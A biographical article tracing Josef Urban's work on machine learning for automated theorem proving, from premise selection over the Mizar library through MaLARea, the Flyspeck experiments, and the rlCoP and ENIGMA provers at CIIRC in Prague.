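# Josef Urban: a career in machine learning and automated proof, from the Mizar library to Prague's CIIRC and after

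## Studies in Prague and first experiments on the Mizar library, 1992–2005

Josef Urban is a Czech computer scientist who combines machine learning with automated theorem proving over large libraries of computer-checked mathematics. He was among the first to show that a program can learn from thousands of formal proofs which earlier theorems a new proof is likely to need. Since 2025 he has directed an independent research institute in Prague.

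Formal mathematics consists of definitions, theorems and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. People write it in a proof assistant, a program that checks their work and often fills in small gaps. Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk's *History of Interactive Theorem Proving* describes a wide range of such systems, from those that only check a detailed human proof to those that do much of the proving under human guidance. An automated theorem prover (ATP) takes a conjecture and a set of axioms or earlier theorems and searches for a proof without human guidance, typically by assuming that the conjecture is false and deriving consequences until two of them contradict each other. The number of possible consequences grows so fast that the search often runs out of time, and every irrelevant premise makes this worse.

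Urban built his early work on Mizar, a proof assistant created in 1973 by Andrzej Trybulec, a Polish topologist with an interest in linguistics. According to Urban, Trybulec meant to quickly write a system that could check his doctoral thesis and then return to mathematics. In *The Mizar Project*, Trybulec (1991) gave the objective as staying as close as possible to the language of mathematical papers while letting a machine verify the result. In the proof assistant HOL, by contrast, every inference reduces to a few very simple rules, users program their own proof methods on top of these, and the resulting proofs are very unlike those in textbooks, as Harrison explains in *A Mizar Mode for HOL*. Harrison added a Mizar-like style to HOL to get some of Mizar's readability. In *Mizar*, Paulson (2026) called Trybulec's system the first usable proof assistant for mathematics and apologised for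 having overlooked it.

Urban chose Mizar in particular because its community focused on building a single large library, as he explains in *Automated Reasoning for Mizar*. That work had begun in 1989, and by 2004 the library held almost 800 articles, each building on earlier ones and all resting on one set of axioms for set theory. Mizar's style of proof also suited a learning program. An author states an intermediate fact and then lists, after the word "by", the earlier theorems that justify it, so every human proof in the library includes a record of the theorems its author used.

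### Vopěnka, Bundy, Lenat and a first thesis

Urban entered Charles University in Prague in 1992, three years after the Velvet Revolution, and studied mathematics and economics. He took a bachelor's degree in economics in 1995 with a thesis on post-revolution inflation, for which he collected data and looked for conjectures to explain them. From the start of his mathematics studies, he attended Petr Vopěnka's lectures on the foundations of mathematical thinking. Vopěnka had just returned to teaching after serving as education minister. Urban specialised in logic and set theory. In Hosni's *Interview with Josef Urban* (2023), he recalls that as he trained on increasingly hard exercises, he began to wonder how much of "solving math problems" a machine could do.

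Urban knew Gödel, Church and Turing had shown that no procedure can decide every mathematical question. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued from such theorems that human mathematicians can do things machines cannot, but Urban found him unconvincing. He thought his own competence had come from studying theory and past solutions, exploring, and learning from what worked and what failed.

Petr Štěpánek, whose interests ranged from set theory to automated reasoning and the logic programming language Prolog, supervised Urban's master's thesis. Two writers Urban read in those years shaped his later work. Alan Bundy's writing on computer models of mathematical reasoning convinced him that a prover needs heuristics specific to its subject, because uniform search procedures are not enough, even those that would in theory find every proof. He also liked Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, a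 program that proposed concepts and conjectures. But Lenat had since turned to Cyc, a project to encode the world's knowledge and problem-solving heuristics by hand. Urban disagreed with this approach because he thought computers should be able to learn the intuitions of a field, as people do. (He told Hosni that he had never really worked with Cyc, so he was judging its plan rather than its performance.) The Mizar library was also made by hand, and Freek Wiedijk once estimated that this took about 90 person-years. Urban was content for people to write the theorems, but he wanted the machine to find the heuristics.

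Urban first tried this in his 1998 master's thesis, using inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from examples. The experiments were small, and one concerned how to apply an initial set of rules in the proof of Rolle's theorem. *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues, 2024), a survey Urban co-authored, calls the thesis "perhaps the first attempt" to learn symbolic heuristics over a formal library of this kind. In the interview with Hosni, Urban calls it "not very successful". Štěpánek remarked that "dreams are killed by being pursued", and took him on as a doctoral student.

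### Białystok and the tools for Mizar authors

Urban began writing Mizar articles during his doctorate, which ran from October 1998 to December 2004. His *Scientific CV of Josef Urban, Ph.D* (2021) lists two articles from 2001 on large cardinals, infinite sizes so big that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove they exist. The articles include formal proofs that measurable and Mahlo cardinals are also inaccessible, and that an inaccessible cardinal yields a model of those axioms. In 2002 he followed these with five articles on order-sorted algebras, which are algebraic structures whose elements belong to sorts, where one sort can include another, as the integers include the natural numbers.

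Urban spent February to August of both 2002 and 2004 at the University of Białystok, where Trybulec's team developed Mizar, funded by a European research training network. He also wrote software for Mizar authors. By his own account, most of them came to use MizarMode, his authoring environment for the text editor Emacs. MoMM searched roughly a million mathematical propositions for ones that matched what an author was trying to prove. The Mizar Proof Advisor, which grew out of his thesis experiments, gave authors hints about which theorems to cite.

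### Translating the library

The provers of the time could not read Mizar. Ingo Dahn's ILF project had already worked on translating Mizar texts for provers, and Urban used many of its ideas, along with code by Czesław Byliński of the Mizar team, to build MPTP (Mizar Problems for Theorem Proving). He describes the system in *MPTP* (Urban, 2004), published in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning*.

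Mizar proofs leave much of what they rely on unstated. Mizar variables have types, so an author can declare once that A is an ordinal number and the checker will keep track of it, whereas most provers worked in first-order logic without types. MPTP turns the declaration into an explicit condition ("for every A, if A is an ordinal, then ...") and adds formulas for background facts that the checker applies automatically, such as the fact that two sets are never members of each other. For each theorem, it creates one problem for a prover, consisting of the theorem as a conjecture, the background formulas, and the earlier theorems and definitions that the human author cited.

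Background formulas made the problems large, with an average of about 570 formulas each, so Urban wrote a filter that starts from the symbols in the cited premises and adds a background formula only when the symbols already present require it. This reduced the average to about 73. The first version of MPTP produced some 30,000 problems from whole theorems and another 630,000 from single proof steps. But it did not record the small calculations that Mizar's checker does by itself, such as 6 = (8 + 10)/3, and it could not handle proofs that cited certain kinds of statement.

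### Proving with the human author's premises

With the translation in place, Urban could test whether a prover would find a proof when someone had already picked the right premises. Trybulec was rather pessimistic. SPASS, running on 700 MHz processors with a limit of 300 seconds per problem, proved 11,222 of 27,449 theorems, or 40.9%. Urban gave Hosni this figure as "about 40%" nearly two decades later. The abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Exploring and Combining Deductive and Inductive Reasoning in Large Libraries* (2004), gives "about one third" for the same run because it counts all 33,527 usable theorems in the library, including 6,078 that MPTP could not yet turn into fair problems.

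In 625 cases SPASS established that the conjecture did not follow from the formulas supplied, usually because the translation had lost something. Urban was also sure that some of the successes were illegitimate, since the background formulas came from a whole article and could include facts that appeared only after the theorem in question. With the filter, SPASS found some 10,100 proofs within 40 seconds, about nine in ten of its successes, compared with 3,984 in the same time without it.

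### Learning to choose the premises

Someone proving a new theorem does not know in advance which of the library's tens of thousands of statements they will need, and the provers of 2003 were designed to work from a handful of axioms. Choosing a small, useful subset of the statements is called premise selection, and Urban treated it as a statistical problem.

He described each theorem by the symbols in it, about 7,000 different ones across the library, and trained a naive Bayes classifier on some 33,000 proved theorems. From each proof the classifier learned to associate the symbols of the theorem with the premises its author had cited, and also with the theorem itself, since a theorem about certain symbols may help to prove another about the same ones. For a new conjecture it then scores every candidate premise. The score is the share of past proofs that used the premise, multiplied, for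 each symbol in the conjecture, by how often that symbol occurred in the theorems those proofs established. (The method is "naive" because it multiplies these shares as if symbols occurred independently of one another.)

Suppose the conjecture is "the square of an even number is even", with the symbols *even* and *square*, and the library holds 1,000 proofs. All the numbers in this table are invented.

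| Candidate premise | Past proofs using it | Of these, theorem contains *even* | Of these, theorem contains *square* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A product with an even factor is even | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.0080 |
| The square of *n* is *n* times *n* | 50 | 10% | 80% | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0040 |
| *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* | 200 | 5% | 5% | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0005 |

Commutativity of addition is used most often of the three premises but ranks last, because the theorems it helped to prove were mostly about other things. The top two are enough for the prover. The rule about products ranks first, even though it doesn't contain the symbol *square*, because past proofs about squares used it. Blaauwbroek and colleagues recount that the early methods without learning, one of which came with the Isabelle proof assistant's Sledgehammer tool in 2004, compared the symbols of the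 formulas directly, favouring overlap and rare symbols.

To measure the real classifier, Urban split the library at random into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. Human proofs used about ten premises on average, and the classifier's first 100 suggestions covered about 70% of them. This agrees with what he told Hosni, except that in the interview he describes a classifier trained only on theorems from earlier in the library. In the paper, the 70% comes from the random split, in which the classifier had also seen later theorems. Urban also ran the chronological test, which is fairer for an author adding a new article. In that test, 30 suggestions covered about half of the human premises.

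Half may be enough, because a theorem can have more than one proof. In the last experiment, Urban gave SPASS the top 30 suggestions from the chronological run and 40 seconds per theorem. It proved 4,825 of all 33,527 theorems with no human help in choosing premises. That is 14.4%, which he rounds to 15% in the interview and to one in seven in the thesis. The 40% and the 15% can't be compared directly, since the first run had a longer time limit and left out the theorems that MPTP could not handle.

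In an appendix to his thesis, Urban follows a single theorem through all of this. It states that if two alephs (infinite cardinals indexed by ordinals) are equal, then so are their indices. The human proof cites two earlier theorems, which the advisor ranked third and sixth. With the human premises and filtered background, SPASS derived 62 clauses and finished in 0.05 seconds. With the advisor's 30 suggestions, it derived 9,289 clauses in about seven seconds and found a different proof, which used six library theorems instead of two. Urban observed that stopping at six suggestions would have made the problem much easier, but that the extra suggestions had also made a new proof more likely.

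Urban anticipated the complaint that the machine was proving the easy theorems, so that a seventh of the theorems represented much less than a seventh of the labour. He answered that authors could call the prover on any intermediate step, including steps inside hard proofs. He had no figures for this at the time, because MPTP did not yet export the inner structure of proofs.

*MPTP 0.2* (Urban, 2006) reports that the second version exported Mizar proofs in full and that its translation, arithmetic aside, no longer produced unprovable problems. Working fully automatically, provers solved about one in five of the theorems without arithmetic. Some of the rise from the earlier rate must come from the better translation and the exclusion of arithmetic, so it is weak evidence of better learning. More surprisingly, 329 of the machine's proofs were shorter than the ones in the library. Success rates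 on Mizar kept rising, to about 60% by 2021. Much of the gain came from repeating the cycle of proving and learning, which Urban first automated in a system called MaLARea.

### The Prague group

Urban describes persuasion as a secondary goal of the 2004 paper. He had found that people who built formal libraries doubted that provers would ever be of real benefit to them, while people who built provers disapproved of tuning them to one domain. He wrote that "a considerable part" of the work had gone into convincing both groups. Back in Prague, he became an assistant professor at Charles University in July 2005, founded its courses and seminar on automated and interactive theorem proving, and co-founded the Prague Automated Reasoning Group with Štěpánek. Urban lists among its members and alumni Jiří Vyskočil and Petr Pudlák, who had been doctoral students alongside him, and Jan Jakubův and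 Martin Suda, who would both work with him again a decade later.

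## Miami, Prague and Nijmegen, 2006–2015

In April 2006, nine months into his post at Charles University, Urban moved to the University of Miami on a European Marie Curie fellowship. His host was Geoff Sutcliffe, the long-time developer of TPTP, a library of thousands of problems for comparing automated provers. With MPTP, Urban could add tens of thousands more, or millions if he counted the steps inside proofs. The provers of the time could not handle a library that large, so he and Sutcliffe made a smaller test from part of it.

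The MPTP Challenge consists of 252 Mizar theorems that lead up to the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which states that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. About 1,000 more formulas supply the definitions and other facts the proofs need. Urban gave his systems a single time limit, such as a day, for the whole collection, so a system could prove the easy theorems first and use what it learned from them on the rest. Urban credits the challenge with giving rise to the large-theory division of CASC, the annual competition between automated provers.

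### MaLARea and the proving-learning loop

The first program he wrote for the challenge was MaLARea, the Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning. (The name "sounds awfully generic today", he told Hosni, which he took as a sign of how few people worked on the subject in 2006.)

MaLARea first runs ordinary provers on all the problems, and they solve some, usually the easier ones. It then trains a classifier on these proofs, as Urban had earlier done with human-written proofs, but describes each theorem by its terms as well as its symbols. The provers retry every unsolved problem with only the premises that the classifier ranks highest, and they prove some on which they had previously run out of time. MaLARea adds the new proofs to its training data and repeats the cycle. Although the provers themselves don't change, MaLARea solved more problems on large-theory benchmarks than they could solve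 alone.

In 2008 Urban, Sutcliffe, Petr Pudlák and Jiří Vyskočil extended the system so that it could also learn from failures. A program can sometimes find a mathematical structure in which all the chosen premises hold but the conjecture does not. Such a counterexample shows that the conjecture cannot be proved from those premises.

Cezary Kaliszyk, a computer scientist at the University of Innsbruck, later ran a loop of this kind with Urban over the whole Mizar library, which by then held 57,897 theorems. Kaliszyk and Urban (2013), in *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40*, give the running total after each pass:

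| Pass | Premises given to the provers | Theorems proved so far | New in this pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those of the human proof, with background facts | 27,842 (48%) | 27,842 |
| 2 | The same, with less relevant background removed | 29,519 (51%) | 1,677 |
| 3 | The learner's choice from all earlier theorems | 30,889 (53.4%) | 1,370 |
| 4 | The same, after retraining | 31,599 (54.6%) | 710 |
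| 5 | The same, after retraining | 32,010 (55.3%) | 411 |
| 6 | The same, after retraining | 32,165 (55.6%) | 155 |

The second pass also used two more provers, so learning does not account for all of that gain. From the third pass on, the provers could use theorems that the human author had never cited, and they proved 2,646 theorems that they had failed to prove from the author's own premises. The gains shrank with each pass but did not stop. In *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2012) remark that improving such a system "gets addictive", and recall that in 2008 MaLARea was still finding new Mizar proofs after a month.

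MaLARea won the Mizar category of CASC in 2008. At a special edition for the Turing centenary in Manchester in 2012, it solved the most Mizar problems but took second place. In 2013 it came first in the large-theory, HOL and Mizar categories. The Mizar problems came from Urban's own translation, so he knew them better than most of his competitors did.

### From Prague to Nijmegen

Urban returned to Prague from Miami and left Charles University in March 2009. By his own account, he disagreed with the department's new head, and after several conflicts both he and Vyskočil, his main collaborator, left. He spent that spring at the American University of Armenia. In September he became a postdoctoral researcher at Radboud University Nijmegen, in Herman Geuvers's group, which also included Freek Wiedijk and Henk Barendregt. He stayed for six years.

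His first task there was to put formal mathematics on a wiki, where many people could edit it. An article in a formal library depends on earlier ones, so a careless edit can break proofs elsewhere. Urban and his colleagues soon moved from ordinary wiki software to Git, a version-control system, and added scripts that check the proofs and link each term to its definition. They built such wikis for Mizar and Coq, another proof assistant.

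Tom Heskes's machine learning group shared a floor with Geuvers's group, and Urban began working with Heskes's group on premise selection. A Dutch research council grant paid for a doctoral student, Daniel Kühlwein, whom Urban supervised with Heskes, Geuvers and Evgeni Tsivtsivadze. Urban (2013), in *AI over Large Formal Knowledge Bases*, cites a 2010 test in which E, a leading prover, solved only 2% of the Mizar problems when given the large library without help selecting premises. SInE, a filter that picks premises by their symbols without any learning, raised this to 6%, or 15% at its strictest setting.

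On a smaller benchmark of 2,078 Mizar problems, naive Bayes did 44% better than SInE. Kernel methods, which use a more elaborate measure of similarity between formulas, did 50% better. Combining the kernel method's ranking with SInE's gave another 10%. But the kernel methods required too much computation to run easily over the whole library. By 2013 Kaliszyk and Urban had roughly matched them with the much faster nearest-neighbour method, which finds the past theorems most similar to the conjecture and recommends the premises their proofs used.

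Kühlwein, Kaliszyk and Urban also worked with Jasmin Blanchette, a developer of Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool, to add learned premise selection to it. People in the field now call such a link between a proof assistant and outside provers a "hammer", a term that Kaliszyk and Urban attribute to Paulson.

### Guiding the search inside the prover

A premise selector runs once, before the prover starts. In 2010 Urban, Vyskočil and Štěpánek began using a learner during the search as well, an approach called internal guidance. They built their system, MaLeCoP (Machine Learning Connection Prover), around leanCoP, a compact prover by Jens Otten.

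leanCoP works backwards from the goal. It picks a claim that it still has to establish and looks for a fact that would settle it, which usually creates further claims. The proof is complete when none are left. Several facts may fit at any point, and after a wrong choice the prover can spend a long time on a dead end before it backs up and tries another. MaLeCoP learned from the branches that earlier searches had completed, and consulted the learner at practically every choice. According to Urban, this cut the average search about twentyfold.

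That figure is a count of steps, though, and each step now took much longer. A fast prover makes a great many inferences in the time a learner takes to produce one piece of advice, so the advice has to save more time than it takes. Premise selection uses the learner only once per problem. Urban told Hosni that a slower prover also gets through fewer rounds of the proving-learning loop and so produces fewer proofs to learn from. He and Kaliszyk made a faster version, FEMaLeCoP, but by his own account internal guidance was not convincing until 2018.

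In 2012 Urban tried evolving search strategies for provers such as E, using a system he called the Blind Strategymaker, or BliStr. A strategy is a particular setting of the many parameters that control a prover's search. Experts usually wrote strategies by hand.

It starts with a few expert strategies and a large set of problems, and gives each strategy the problems it is best at. It then randomly changes a strategy and tests the variants briefly on those easy problems. A variant that solves them faster gets a longer trial on a much wider set, and any problems it solves there for the first time become training problems for the next round. Urban compares the strategies to predators that specialise in certain prey and find more to eat as they improve. Testing random changes directly on unsolved problems would be very inefficient, because most variants would fail and there would be no way to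 tell which had come closer to a solution.

Urban reported that thirty hours of this strategy search improved the prover E by 25% on Mizar problems. He compared his version, which tried a series of strategies in turn, with E's automatic mode, which chose a single strategy for each problem. Some of the gain may therefore have come simply from trying several strategies. The finished strategies ran at the prover's full speed because all the learning had taken place beforehand.

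### Kaliszyk and the proof of the Kepler conjecture

Urban's most productive partnership of these years was with Kaliszyk, and began around 2011. They turned to Flyspeck, a library with a very different origin from Mizar's. In 1611 Johannes Kepler, then in Prague, conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a pyramid, in which they fill about 74% of space. Tom Hales proved this in 1998 with some 300 pages of argument and a large amount of computation, as Urban recounts in *AI4REASON*, a talk on his later European project. The proof was so hard to check that Hales started Flyspeck to remove any doubt by formalising all of it in the proof assistant HOL Light, which he finished doing in 2014.

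Kaliszyk and Urban went through the Flyspeck library's 14,185 theorems in order, starting from the axioms. For each theorem, they trained the learner only on the earlier theorems and their proofs. The learner ranked the earlier theorems by how useful they were likely to be, and the provers received a fixed number from the top of the list, such as 32 or 128. The best combination of learner, number of premises and prover proved 24% of a sample of the theorems, with 30 seconds for each. Because different combinations proved different theorems, Kaliszyk and Urban tried 435 of them and chose 14 that complemented each other well. Running in parallel with one processor each, these proved 39% in the same time. By April 2013 they had raised this to 47%, partly by giving more weight to rare features when comparing theorems.

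Kaliszyk and Urban also found that human proofs made poor training data. A HOL Light proof depended on about 62 earlier facts on average, many of them useless to a prover. For example, 14,122 theorems depended on the definition of "and". The provers' own proofs typically used about four facts. When Kaliszyk and Urban trained only on the provers' proofs, the share of sampled theorems that their best method at the time could prove rose from 29.4% to 31.9%.

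*HOL(y)Hammer* (Kaliszyk and Urban, 2013) describes an online service based on this work. Users could upload their own HOL Light projects and ask for a proof of any statement about the concepts in them.

The Mizar result followed later in 2013, as a present for the system's fortieth anniversary. Trybulec, who had been pessimistic about Urban's first experiment, had died shortly before. Kaliszyk and Urban proved 40.6% of all the Mizar theorems without human help, using 14 methods in parallel for 30 seconds. The best earlier result for the whole library was 18%, with a single method. The best single method in the new study proved 27.3%, so better methods account for less than half of the improvement and the rest came from running many at once. The result was 44% on the sample of theorems they used to choose the 14 methods, but the figure for the full library is fairer.

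### What the machine proved

One of the Flyspeck theorems states that a face of a polyhedron is itself a polyhedron. In HOL Light a polyhedron is any region that finitely many flat boundaries cut out, in any number of dimensions. The human proof takes 23 lines. The machine found a shorter one from four facts already in the library:

- every polyhedron is convex;
- a face of a convex set is the part of the set that lies in the face's affine hull, the smallest flat space containing the face (for one side of a cube, this is a plane);
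- an affine hull is always a polyhedron;
- the intersection of two polyhedra is a polyhedron.

Anyone given these four facts can finish the proof in a minute, but finding them among thousands of others is hard. Kaliszyk and Urban suggest that their system succeeds largely by picking exactly the right premises, because a big library written by people contains so much overlap that many theorems have a short proof from such premises.

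In December 2013, Urban discussed these results with Muehlhauser in *Josef Urban on Machine Learning and Automated Reasoning*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. He said that for 47% of the Flyspeck lemmas, the only mental effort left was to state them formally, but added that they had to be quite easy to prove from lemmas already in the library. That is a big condition, because Hales and his colleagues had divided a huge proof into 14,000 small steps, chosen the definitions and put everything in a workable order. Hales estimated the whole effort at about 20 person-years. The machine received each step with all the earlier ones in place and did not have to choose which lemma would be worth proving next.

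The percentages also give every theorem equal weight, whether its proof takes two lines or five hundred. When Urban first faced the complaint that his provers were only doing the easy theorems, he had no figures to answer it. He and Kaliszyk now counted the lines in the human proofs of the theorems that the machine could prove with either human or learned premises. These theorems made up 55% of the named theorems in the Mizar library, but their proofs made up only 23.2% of the lines. The share of lines must be lower still for theorems the machine proved without any human help. The comparison leaves out the smaller steps inside long proofs, and Kaliszyk and Urban expected the share to rise considerably if these were counted.

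One of the exceptions among the long proofs was a Mizar theorem with a 534-line human proof, which the machine proved from five earlier facts. The theorem mirrors an earlier one, and its author had repeated the whole argument with the mirrored concepts. The machine used the symmetry to derive the theorem from the earlier one. Kaliszyk and Urban checked about a dozen of the most striking shortcuts and found that all of them were valid in Mizar.

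### The 2013 forecasts and the 2014 bets

In his 2013 overview, Urban gives his basic motivation as "the dream of scientific AI", in which computers would understand and develop mathematics, physics, medicine, economics and even politics, rather than only help people write formal proofs. He thought mathematics was the place to start because it had more human reasoning in a form that computers could fully read than any other field. The people behind the QED Manifesto, a 1990s call to formalise all of mathematics, had complained that AI was drawing away people who could have helped them, but Urban thought that AI and formalisation needed each other.

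Muehlhauser asked him what he expected in the next 20 years. Urban replied that "AI predictions usually happen, but often take longer than expected." One breakthrough he considered "quite reachable" in that time was for computers to translate most mathematics textbooks written in LaTeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics, into formal mathematics. Computers had lacked matching informal and formal texts to train on, a large enough store of background knowledge, and provers strong enough to fill the gaps that textbooks leave to the reader. All three had changed a lot recently, and "unless we are really lazy" he believed the breakthrough would mostly happen. The first results might fall short of manual formalisation, but each newly translated book would provide more material to learn from, so progress might then accelerate.

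Muehlhauser also asked whether software would replace some research mathematicians, as it had supposedly replaced some paralegals. Urban did not think mathematicians had any reason to "fear AI", "at least at the moment". He said that more and more of them were wondering why computers still understood so little mathematics, and that anyone who had tried to write formal proofs was praying for better automation. He expected mathematically minded people to have plenty of work checking and repairing complicated software, laws and economic systems.

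He ended with what he called a "concrete and refutable prediction". The provers could now prove 47% of the Flyspeck lemmas and 40% of the Mizar ones, and in 20 years they would prove 80% of both. He allowed only the same hardware and resources and the same versions of the libraries. Faster computers would therefore not count, and neither would new lemmas that made the old theorems easier. Earlier in the same answer, he had said that he did not really know how good provers would be by then. (By 2021 the Mizar figure was 58.4%, within 420 seconds of processor time, or 14 processors for 30 seconds, according to an email from Urban that Rute (2024) posted on a forum for users of the Lean proof assistant.)

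In May 2014, Urban gave a talk at the Institut Henri Poincaré in Paris, *Inductive and Deductive AI over Large Formal Libraries*, which included a slide headed "Betting (putting money where my mouth is)". He offered three bets and was ready to stake up to 10,000 euros. Hales immediately offered to add money on Urban's side.

Later copies of the slide give the terms of two of the bets. One repeats the 80% forecast for Flyspeck and Mizar, again over 20 years and with the hardware and library versions of 2014. The other, which also appears in the slides *Two Obstacles to Strong Computer Support for Math*, is that within 25 years computers will automatically parse half of the top-level statements in master's-level LaTeX textbooks and give each its correct formal meaning. This is more cautious than what he had told Muehlhauser five months earlier, because it allows five more years, covers half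 of the statements rather than most textbooks, and does not require the computer to understand the proofs.

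## The research group at CIIRC, 2015–2024

In 2015 Urban won a Consolidator grant from the European Research Council (ERC), worth about €1.5 million over five years. He liked the people and the research environment in Nijmegen, but he took the grant to the new Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics (CIIRC) at the Czech Technical University (CTU) in Prague. He told Hosni that it "felt like a good opportunity" to build an international group in Czechia that worked at ERC level. By his account, his project was the first ERC project at CTU.

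The project, AI4REASON, which shares its name with the institute Urban has directed since 2025, had five aims. Urban wanted to choose premises better, guide the individual inferences inside provers, and invent useful lemmas and conjectures. He also wanted to combine these methods in feedback loops like MaLARea's, and to begin work on autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into formal mathematics. *Combining automated reasoning and machine learning for more robust AI*, on the EU's project database CORDIS, gives a target of automatically proving at least 50% more theorems in projects such as Flyspeck and seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel.

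A second and larger grant paid for most of the group's growth. CIIRC CTU's *Artificial Intelligence and Reasoning* puts it at CZK 127.3 million, about €5 million, from EU structural funds and the Czech education ministry, for June 2017 to June 2023. Its main goal was to build a research group under Urban, with Nijmegen and Innsbruck as partners. He became head of the group in 2018 and of CIIRC's artificial intelligence department in 2021. His main colleagues there were:

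- Jan Jakubův, who came in 2015 and became the main developer of ENIGMA, a system that guides the prover E.
- Chad Brown, who came in 2016 and worked on GRUNGE, a benchmark for comparing provers that use different logics. In 2024 he and Gauthier published a formal proof that the Ramsey number R(4,5) is 25, which means that among any 25 people there are either four who all know each other or five who are all strangers.
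- Karel Chvalovský, who came in 2017 and brought decision trees and neural networks into ENIGMA.
- Thibault Gauthier, who came in 2018. Under Kaliszyk's supervision he had written TacticToe, which learns which tactics (commands that carry out a larger proof step) to apply in the proof assistant HOL4. It proved 66% of that system's library with 60 seconds per theorem.
- Martin Suda, who came in 2018 and added learned guidance to Vampire, which Urban calls the best prover of the last decade or two.
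- Mirek Olšák, who designed a neural network that reads the structure of formulas and ignores the names of the symbols.
- Mikoláš Janota, who had worked on Microsoft's solver Z3 and heads CIIRC's formal methods group, according to RICAIP's *Mikoláš Janota*, a profile from an industrial research centre.

In 2016 Urban co-founded a yearly conference, Artificial Intelligence and Theorem Proving (AITP), which grew from 30 participants that year to 80 in 2019. He gave many talks and informally advised new groups elsewhere. The AI4REASON project produced over 70 papers. One of the first, listed in CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence for Large-Scale Computer-Assisted Reasoning*, used deep neural networks to choose premises. Urban wrote it in 2016 with Alex Alemi, François Chollet, Geoffrey Irving and Christian Szegedy, who were all at Google.

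### rlCoP: proof search as a game

MaLeCoP had shown that a learner could save a prover many steps, but each step became much slower. In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues returned to leanCoP, a small connection prover that works backwards from its goal, and treated its search as a game. They took their method from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Zombori, Urban and Brown (2020) point out in *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover* that connection proving resembles Go in that the order of the choices matters.

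leanCoP normally tries all short proofs before any longer one, so it will eventually find a proof if one exists. Kaliszyk and Urban removed this rule along with the other built-in heuristics, which Urban says were interfering with the learned guidance. What remained was a prover that picked steps at random and could follow an endless branch. They then added a tree search and two learned models, and called the result rlCoP.

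The search makes thousands of short trial runs. At each point in a run it takes the step with the highest score:

score = w/n + c · p · √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of earlier runs that took this step, w is their total reward, and N is the number of runs that reached this point. The first term is the step's average reward so far. The second is a bonus for steps the search has rarely tried, multiplied by p, a learned estimate of how promising the step is. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus.

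Suppose 100 runs have reached a point with two possible steps. Step A has had 80 tries with an average reward of 0.30, and its p is 0.3. Step B has had 20 tries with an average reward of 0.20, and its p is 0.5. With c = 2, the value used in rlCoP, A scores 0.44 and B scores 0.68, so the search tries B next even though A has the higher average reward. B's bonus shrinks with each try, so if its rewards stay low, the search goes back to A.

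Each run ends when it reaches a partial proof that the search has not seen before. The reward is a second model's estimate of how likely this partial proof is to lead to a complete one. After 2,000 runs the prover commits to one step and starts again from there. Once it has attempted all the problems, the first model trains on how often the search took each step, and the second trains on whether the attempt ended in a proof. Both models are collections of decision trees. Kaliszyk and Urban had briefly tried neural networks, which were slower and not significantly more accurate.

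For the main experiment, they took 32,524 Mizar problems that other provers had already solved, trained rlCoP on 90% of them and kept the rest for testing. They limited every prover to 200,000 inferences per problem.

| Prover | Unseen problems proved, out of 3,252 |
|---|---|
| Random steps | 431 |
| rlCoP, tree search without learning | 804 |
| leanCoP (reimplemented) | 1,143 |
| rlCoP after 1 round of learning | 1,354 |
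| rlCoP after 5 rounds | 1,624 |
| rlCoP after 10 rounds | 1,621 |

After five rounds of training, rlCoP performed twice as well as it had untrained and 42% better than leanCoP. Another five rounds brought no further improvement. Zombori, Urban and Brown later found one flaw in the training, which was that rlCoP had learned which steps to prefer from failed searches as well as successful ones. Their own prover did significantly better when it learned these preferences only from successful searches.

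Comparing the provers at an equal number of inferences favours rlCoP, because it gets about four times as much time. Consulting the models slows it to some 16,000 inferences a second, against leanCoP's 64,000. The extra time does not explain the whole lead. leanCoP proved 43% of the full collection with 4 million inferences per problem, which take it about a minute, while rlCoP proved 50% of the unseen problems with 200,000 inferences, which take it about 12 seconds.

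### ENIGMA and the ten-second limit

leanCoP is a small program, and the strongest provers work differently. E starts from the axioms and the negated conjecture, which it breaks up into simple statements called clauses. It repeatedly picks one waiting clause, combines it with all the clauses it has picked before, and adds the consequences to those waiting, until it derives a contradiction. Success depends heavily on which clause E picks next.

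ENIGMA learns to choose clauses for the theorem prover E. The clauses E picked in each successful search become training examples, positive if they ended up in the proof and negative if they did not. A set of 200 decision trees learns to tell the two apart. In the best version, the trees choose about half of the clauses and E's usual rules choose the rest.

Across the whole Mizar library, the clauses had more than a million distinct features, too many for fast training. Jakubův and Urban used hashing, which assigns each feature to one of 32,768 slots by a fixed formula and lets several features share a slot. Hashing had also made it practical to train rlCoP on all of Mizar, and Urban says it barely reduced accuracy.

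Jakubův and Urban (2019), in *Hammering Mizar by Learning Clause Guidance*, started from a strong E strategy found by automatic strategy search. Given the premises used in the human-written proofs and ten seconds per problem, it solved 14,933 of 57,880 Mizar problems. After one round of learning, the guided version solved 20,366, and after four rounds 23,753. Deeper decision trees raised this to 25,397, 70% more than the original strategy. The final version failed on only 183 of the problems that the original strategy had solved.

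This comparison is stricter than rlCoP's because the ten-second limit includes the time E spends evaluating the trees. With the deepest trees, E generated about 30% fewer clauses per second than with the shallowest, but still achieved the best result. E was also a much stronger baseline than leanCoP. Urban calls ENIGMA probably the project's greatest practical breakthrough.

The ENIGMA test was easier in two other respects. First, the 70% gain is over a single strategy. Jakubův and Urban also ran their six best older strategies for ten seconds each. Together these solved 22,068 problems, and ENIGMA solved 18% more in the same total of 60 seconds. Second, they trained and tested ENIGMA on the same problems, whereas rlCoP was tested on unseen ones, so part of ENIGMA's score may have come from training on proofs of the same theorems.

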